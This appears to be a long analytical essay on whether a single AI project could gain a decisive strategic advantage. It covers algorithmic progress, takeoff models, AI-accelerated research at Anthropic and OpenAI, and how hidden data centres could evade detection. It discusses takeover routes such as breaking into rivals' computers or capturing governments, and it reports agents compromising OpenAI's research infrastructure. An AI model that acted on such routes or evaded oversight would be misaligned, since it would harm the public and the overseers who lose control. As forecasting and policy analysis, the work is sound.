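The retrospective concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though it allows for anything from a tie to a clear win. Hanson was right about all three questions in the middle of the table, which matter most here because they concern whether improvements spread and whether a small team could have enough hardware. Almost every leading system is now a transformer, so a better method for one usually works for the others.

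But Hanson had also predicted that an AI able to use Cyc would come well before one able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing, without anyone building thousands of separate parts for them. A simple design with enough text and compute became good at a very wide range of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's account of what intelligence is made of.

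### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Researchers have since tried to measure how many ideas mattered. One study estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, so developers could get the same performance with about 1/22,000 of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later investigated which algorithms were responsible.

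Researchers began with a small modern language model and removed its improvements to see how much each had added to its efficiency. Most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined gain was 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times found by multiplying the separate gains.

They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. It was 8 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend gave an advantage of about 77 times at the compute typical of 2017 and about 350 times at the compute typical of 2023. A second change, a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more text, contributed a further factor of 3.7 by 2023.

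Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The two large changes supplied 10.4 of these doublings, and everything else they counted supplied 1.3. So Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how many ideas mattered than the 2023 retrospective suggests.

However, the ideas did not help a team with little compute very much. At about 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, the same years of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives similar figures for 2017 to 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months if compute grew as it actually did, and about every 13 months if it stayed at 10^18 operations. A small team might also fail to notice that it had found the next transformer, because such an idea can look unimpressive until somebody tries it with a lot of compute.

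This account depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. If LSTMs improve with scale slightly faster than the experiments suggest, the transformer accounts for less of the gain. The two large changes still supplied most of the gain when the researchers varied this assumption by 25 per cent either way. The researchers also did not test better training data, which could explain some of the gap between their figure of 3,360 and the earlier figure of 22,000.

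Data may matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in data since 2019 with improvements in the model and its training recipe. They found that data had contributed more, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may have come from better data. Cleaning and selecting text involves many small decisions, which is much closer to Hanson's picture.

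A company could still pull ahead if it kept enough of these ideas and decisions to itself. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for this advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It tested whether some companies' models consistently scored higher on a broad exam than expected from the compute used to train them.

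Some developers used their compute more efficiently than others. Microsoft got as much out of its compute as a typical small developer would have got out of 60 times as much, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3 times. But these advantages mattered mostly for smaller, cheaper models. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals.

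The exam is only one measure, and the data end before training for long reasoning had become standard. Even so, the result makes a secret breakthrough in a basement look very unlikely, and a lead by the richest project look more likely than Hanson's argument suggests. A project that owned most of the chips could lead without better ideas than everyone else, but at present no company owns that many. Berg and Ho's figures imply that the largest American company had only a fifth or a quarter of the country's compute.

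### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano quantified Hanson's objection in his contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, estimating that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

World output was then about $80 trillion a year, so a 10,000-fold gain would give the team the equivalent of $10 trillion, or an eighth of the total, which Christiano accepted was only a modest share. A 1,000-fold gain would give the team $1 trillion, less than global military spending at the time.

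AI budgets have grown enormously since then. A handful of companies planned to spend $300 billion between them in 2025, so $100 billion is a reasonable round figure for a leading company in 2026. World output is now about $120 trillion:

| Yearly budget | Gain needed to reach an eighth of world output | Gain needed to match all of it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, in 2014 | 10,000 times | 80,000 times |
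| $20 billion, in 2026 | 750 times | 6,000 times |
| $100 billion, in 2026 | 150 times | 1,200 times |
| $300 billion, in 2026 | 50 times | 400 times |

The $20 billion row allows for a company that spends most of its money serving customers, and the $300 billion row is roughly what a national project could collect by pooling the companies. By Christiano's standard, the leading company needs a gain of about 150 times, or 7 doublings instead of 13.

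That is still a very large gain, and it has to be relative to everyone else. If AI makes rivals 50 times as productive, the leader has to become 7,500 times as productive. The calculation also treats all spending as if AI could raise its productivity equally. An AI might design a better power station in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for someone to build it.

One commenter replied to Christiano that a project could take over without producing close to half of world output. It might need to match only the strength of the major armies, or it could steal what it could not make. Another commenter gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each, although much of their success was due to epidemics and local allies. Christiano answered that a very rich company is more likely to have its property seized than to get away with seizing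 other people's.

He was more worried about a sudden change in what is valuable. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became worth more than almost everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, partly because investors who saw the change coming would bid up the price of such companies beforehand. The rise in AI spending since 2014 suggests that investors have at least begun to do so.

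### Kokotajlo's model

Hanson and Christiano both assume that the winner must out-innovate everyone else put together. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the winner need not. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries or keep them secret, and can use its own secret discoveries and everything anyone has published.

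Suppose the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas a year, the leading project keeps another 100 of its own secret, and its nearest rival keeps 80. The leader produces less than a tenth of the world's new ideas. But at the end of the year it can use 1,100, its rival 1,080, and everyone else about 1,000. After ten years it is 200 ideas ahead of its rival and 1,000 ahead of the public. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the gap grows faster.

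Kokotajlo looked at wars since the Industrial Revolution to work out how large a lead has to be. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough for world domination, but no country ever had one.

He then borrowed Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, 30 years of progress takes between about four months and three years:

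| Lead | Equivalent at 10 times the speed | Equivalent at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

Kokotajlo's post equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years, but that range is correct for an eighteen-month lead. With the correct figure, a six-month lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

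He thought the leader could keep its secrets for long enough. People and institutions would not leak 10 or 100 times as fast just because technology was improving that quickly. Investors would not necessarily demand quick profits either, since DeepMind had gone for years without making any. Britain had failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but a whole economy is much harder to seal than one company. He put the chance that some project could take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even if AI progressed as Christiano expected.

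### The flaw in the model

Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in this argument a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead, and its rival gains access to 100 new ideas a year. The rival needs three years to get where the leader is now. If progress speeds up tenfold and most of it is public, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months, even if the leader keeps all its secrets. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, which is about as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead was in the twentieth century.

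His own comparison uses two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. The same is true of projects if each relies entirely on its own secret work. Public research acts like a strong tailwind pushing both cars, so the first gains only a little distance and the second soon passes the same signs a fraction of a second later.

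So a faster takeoff makes a lead more dangerous only if the leader's own work causes much of the acceleration. If the acceleration comes mainly from progress everyone shares, the leader roughly keeps its initial advantage. Bostrom's six-month example has the same weakness, at least until the crossover.

Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument but still thinks one project could outpace the rest of the world. He thinks a lead of four months to three years could be decisive if it lasted, and that domination by one project is probably more likely this time than during the Industrial Revolution. A known leader attracts talent and investment, and large companies often lobby for rules that hold back smaller ones. He also suggests that doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to dominate.

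He doesn't derive the 30 per cent from anything, so it is best read as a guess. It is uncomfortably close to the fifth or quarter of the country's compute that the largest American company has, although a company that serves millions of customers cannot use all its chips for research. The tailwind may also be weaker than it was in 2019, because the leading developers publish much less about their methods. But any company that wants to pull ahead now faces several rivals with unpublished methods of their own. All of this could change, depending on how much a company's AI can speed up its own research.

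Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he did not think a company could get that far ahead. Kokotajlo answered that a company might gain control of a government without fighting it, by using AI that nobody else had for lobbying and other political work.

### The American nuclear monopoly

For just over four years, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon yet made, and it did not take over the world. Some people wanted it to exploit this lead. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and for a few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have supported threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

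An attack on the Soviet Union would have been much harder than the destruction of Hiroshima suggests. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and crews needed around two days to assemble each one. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. These were slow, propeller-driven planes that would have had to cross hundreds of miles of defended territory, and the Soviet air force was getting jet fighters. Nobody in Washington knew where all the Soviet nuclear sites were.

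The Soviet Union had also survived worse in 1941 and 1942, when it lost a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany but went on to win the war. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The American atomic monopoly did not even stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

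The American nuclear monopoly was probably not a decisive strategic advantage, though it might have become one. The United States ran down its bomb programme after the war and could have built weapons faster, but its leaders had little reason to hurry because almost every forecaster expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. By 1953 the country had more than a thousand bombs, enough to destroy the Soviet Union as an industrial country, but by then the Soviets had bombs too. If the American lead had been eight years instead of four, it might have been decisive.

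An AI project might be able to use its lead sooner than the Manhattan Project could. The Americans had to make plutonium for every new bomb, but a company can copy a finished model in minutes and needs only enough chips to run the copies. The company would still need to know what to do with the copies, and its rivals would still have their armies.

The United States was also the richest country in the world and had a large share of the world's industry. Grace points out that even if the country could have used the bomb to dominate the world, a small group within the project could hardly have done so. The physicists controlled neither the bombers nor the finished bombs. An AI company, by contrast, keeps its finished models on computers it owns or rents, though its government could change that.

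## Whether AI that does AI research would widen a lead

When AI can do AI research, each version can help build the next, whereas an atomic bomb doesn't help its owner build another. This feedback is the main reason to think that one AI project could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He did not say how long it would take or how many other people would have a similar machine by then.

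### Effort and difficulty

In Bostrom's formula, a system improves at a rate equal to the effort going into it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). Bostrom expected effort to grow and difficulty to fall once AI reached human level. Effort would grow because more people would want to invest and the AI would contribute work of its own. Difficulty would fall because the AI could learn quickly by reading the whole internet and its owners could buy it more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would surely have used up these easy gains long before AI reached human level. That is more or less what happened. Language models learned from much of the internet while they were still poor at most jobs, and their developers already buy enormous numbers of chips, so further gains depend more on research.

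Grace illustrates how far an ordinary product is from the crossover, the point after which a system does most of the work of improving itself. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend half a per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This research feedback is too small to notice. If Google's products helped with nearly everything its employees did, a 10 per cent improvement in all of them might make the employees almost 10 per cent more productive.

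Grace thinks the most controversial step in Bostrom's argument is that a human-level AI would reach the crossover quickly. More effort doesn't always bring much faster progress. She looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of progress.

### Two projects three months apart

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented laboratories, now build AI that does AI research. Each uses its own best model to develop the next, and each fourfold gain in ability takes half as long as the one before. Birch follows exactly the same path as Alder, three months later:

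| Month | Alder's score | Birch's score | Alder's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 times |
| 18 | 16 | 7.1 | 2.3 times |
| 21 | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| 22½ | 256 | 28 | 9 times |
| 23¼ | 1,024 | 41 | 25 times |

Alder's score after *t* months is (24/(24 − *t*))². The formula gives an infinite score at month 24, so something would have to slow Alder down before then.

Birch never falls more than three months behind Alder. At month 21 it has the score that Alder had at month 18. But by month 23 Alder's AI is so much better that Alder might be able to do something Birch could not undo, such as breaking into Birch's computers. AI that does AI research can therefore make a lead decisive without making it longer.

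The lead gets longer only if Alder speeds up more than Birch does. Suppose Alder is three months ahead when it finishes a model that doubles the pace of its research, and that the pace then stays the same. The result after a year depends on what Birch can do:

| What Birch does | Alder's advantage, in months of progress at the old pace | Time Birch needs to reach Alder's present level |
|---|---|---|
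| Never gets a comparable model | 15 | 15 months |
| Builds its own three months after Alder | 6 | 3 months |
| Rents Alder's model from the start | 3 | 6 weeks |
| Copies each of Alder's models a month after Alder finishes it | 2 | 1 month |

If Birch rents the model, it can do the same three months of work twice as fast, so its delay falls by half even though it learns none of Alder's methods.

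Real developers do rent out their models, usually after using them internally for a while. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a developer could add to its advantage through early access to its own models and the money to run them on a large scale. A rival might rent the same model a few months later but be unable to afford as many copies.

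### Would the acceleration keep going?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI did all the research but nobody added chips. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further, but the easy improvements would run out.

The result depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above one, and more time if it is below one. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, so a thousandfold gain, which is about ten doublings, takes about as long as six doublings would at the initial pace. At an *r* of 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and the acceleration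 soon fades. Alder and Birch follow a path with an *r* of 2.

Davidson and Tom Houlden followed this with *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They considered values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, and assumed that full automation would at first speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' worth would. Because the range for *r* includes both runaway growth and a quick slowdown, the model cannot settle the question, but it makes a large acceleration look quite possible.

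Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other. A value well above one means that extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, while a value near zero means they are of little use without more chips.

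Whitfill and Wu estimated about 2.6 with one model and about zero with another. The second model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI models. Limited compute may not prevent a software explosion if small experiments are enough, but it probably will if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size. The transformer's advantage over the older design was much smaller at low levels of compute, which gives some support to the second model's assumption.

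### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, has the best-known timetable for AI speeding up AI research. In early 2026, its fictional American company, OpenBrain, makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would without AI, and in early 2027 about three times as fast. By September 2027 it makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

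The scenario also includes a case much like the three-month example. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, and that autumn it is still only about two months behind. At 50 times the old pace, OpenBrain makes more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. Both sides think they could lose everything by slowing down, although neither has a long lead in time.

The timetable depends on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. A revised model published in December 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier version had, mainly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. Less than a year later, evidence from Anthropic suggested that even the larger speed-ups in the earlier version might have been too low.

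### What METR found at Anthropic

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had far better access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and studied internal figures for benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

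Staff relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
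| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Some of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at the public models could see one jump in the spring, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. He puts METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timetable. The finding also surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, who by Mowshowitz's account had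 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The pace may have doubled for reasons other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic credited its human researchers for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

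AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training without people. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that employees nevertheless saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

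### The missing evidence and Anthropic's account

Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, or that nothing would soon stop it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks.

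Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If Anthropic is right that the redacted details would help other developers go faster, they could probably adopt at least some of its methods, and its advantage would depend partly on secrecy.

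Anthropic had already published its own estimate in an August risk report, which put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

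The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets if progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

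### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must be making the company's researchers far more than twice as productive.

If half of the earlier progress came from more compute and half from better methods, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration and gets a range of four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about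 ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

She compares this to putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, since they would have to coordinate with one another.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people are bad at judging this. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Newer models do seem to speed programmers up, though METR (2026) has found that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. When an earlier Anthropic survey reported a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos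 actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) judged another Anthropic survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was so small.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

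If Cotra is roughly right, a strict shortage of compute hasn't stopped research feedback so far, though it may later. Under Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, a huge increase in labour should have achieved very little once compute ran short. Cotra's calculation also shows that, as ideas get harder to find, AI has to keep making researchers more productive just to hold overall progress at twice the old rate. For progress to keep accelerating, those gains have to grow even faster. Cotra thinks they might, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

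### Whether rivals are speeding up too

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides the most detailed comparable evidence. It reports that the company's research staff now use 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio was below one. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a tenth of researchers use more than $7,000 worth. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August.

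OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents now work more hours than its human researchers, but this is not the crossover, because many of those hours go into routine work.

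These figures don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. The company expects overall progress to lag behind them, and it also had much more compute for experiments than in 2025. In a note on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) points out that faster progress becomes visible only after a new model exists, so any effect of the summer's work might not appear in public scores for months.

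The 2024 speed-up was clearly shared, since Epoch AI links it to a change in training methods among the leading developers. Epoch AI also warns that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much, and METR's finding has the same limit. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so METR mostly compares against this faster period. But Anthropic seems to have lagged for part of that time, so some of its later acceleration may have been catching up.

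No company has pulled far ahead on the tests where scores have risen most since then. OpenAI's models made the sudden gains in mathematics and on the cyber range, and Anthropic's made the one in freelance work. Half of Google's new code now comes from AI. This evidence fits a shared acceleration better than one confined to a single company, though it doesn't prove that the other companies have sped up as much as Anthropic. A shared acceleration would lead to a fast but distributed takeoff.

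Differences in revenue could still widen one company's lead. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, which lets it run more AI researchers and train larger models. Rivals can't close the gap in chips just by learning its methods. Once AI can do much of the research, a company can add researchers by buying chips, without having to find more people to hire.

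A leader can also lose time to safety measures. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. At twice the old pace of research, two weeks of work equals a month of progress at the old pace. Other research continued, however. When stricter rules in August reduced the computing power that went to OpenAI's Astra models, work on other models used about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed.

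Rivals can stay in the race for a while without speeding up quite as much as the leader. If Alder works at twice the old pace and Birch at one and a half times, a three-month lead grows to six months after a year. Alder would finish its takeoff alone only if the difference in pace kept growing or the takeoff were shorter than the lead.

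## Whether a large AI project could stay hidden

An AI project can try to hide its existence, its size, or how capable its AI has become, and it may succeed at one but fail at the others. OpenAI and Anthropic are openly trying to build very capable AI, and anyone can buy satellite images of the data centres they use, but outsiders know much less about their newest models. A secret government laboratory, by contrast, might go undetected but have models that are a year behind.

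### Large projects and small ones

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected governments to find large projects easily but struggle to find small secret ones. Governments might also fail to look, for instance if companies and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous. A commenter on the summary pointed out that successful projects have money, hire well-known experts and go to conferences, so a government could take over the best of them much more easily than it could find and ban all the small ones.

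Small secret projects look less threatening now than they did in 2014. Compute explains most of the difference in performance among the best models, so a group small enough to escape notice is probably too small to build a leading model.

Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that if the United States or China had secretly begun such a project, it would presumably have sparked "persistent rumors", because AI researchers worked so openly. They knew of no credible person who suspected one. But rumours are a poor guide to what a project has achieved. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned their board about a discovery called Q*. The work was real and led to the o1 model ten months later, but outsiders could not tell from the reports whether Q* was a threat to humanity or a program that could do school mathematics.

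A lack of public signs is also weaker evidence against a hidden project in some countries than in others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese demand for AI chips by adding up their likely uses. Its least certain figure covers government surveillance, industry and the military, and it says that military use of AI in China "leaves essentially no public trace".

Recruitment might reveal a secret project. Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers, and colleagues would notice if that many well-known people changed jobs and stopped talking about their work. Flerov inferred the American bomb project from a similar silence in the physics journals. Such silence would be a less useful clue today, because the leading AI companies already publish little about their methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher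 and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that governments could also rely on spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and formal interviews.

### What outsiders can see of a data centre

Epoch AI maps the world's large AI data centres without using spies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers start with news stories, company announcements and social media posts, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it appears as rows of boxes with fans on top. The generators stand in a line along the walls, and the substation is nearby.

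The researchers once knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large area of freshly cleared land there, zoomed in, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the chips use. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure stated in a permit. Permits are a second source because diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners need permission to run them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents the images as a useful independent check on permits and company disclosures.

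The largest site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so large corrections are possible. Epoch AI has published both 946 and 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre used to train Elon Musk's models, and the higher figure would make it the largest.

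Nobody could hide a site like OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which covers about 3.5 square kilometres. But on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its map covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on recent American sites of more than about 100 megawatts, and smaller ones attract less news. Some buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious fans outside.

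### How large a hidden data centre could be

Analysts measure data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a site has to be before outsiders can no longer tell it from an ordinary building:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water chillers, which are very unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
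| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

They conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The evidence for this threshold is thin, because it comes from one open-source program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

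The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the top of that range would be difficult. They get a rough upper limit from sales. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide to their owners, and further work could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

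The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asked how much compute China could divert if it started a year before signing an agreement with the United States to control AI chips. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that, with 80 per cent confidence, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20 million H100-equivalents. The project's own median estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for detection, because its scenario assumes that far more chips will exist by the time of the agreement. The estimate assumes that the American side does its job competently. The project's members had different intuitions about it and say they remain substantially uncertain.

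At today's scale the two estimates overlap, but both rest on judgement rather than on a trial with a deliberately hidden site. Chip smuggling is the closest thing to a trial, and it shows that large numbers of chips can go missing. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. But C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy fewer than 500 H100s at $30,000 each.

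Governments can also overlook projects that are not especially secret. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at data centres, many of them in Xinjiang. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, none of Bloomberg's sources who were familiar with American investigations had known about the construction, or knew of any smuggling network that could supply 100,000 such chips to one place. The construction was therefore easier to confirm than the presence of the chips.

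### What a hidden site could do

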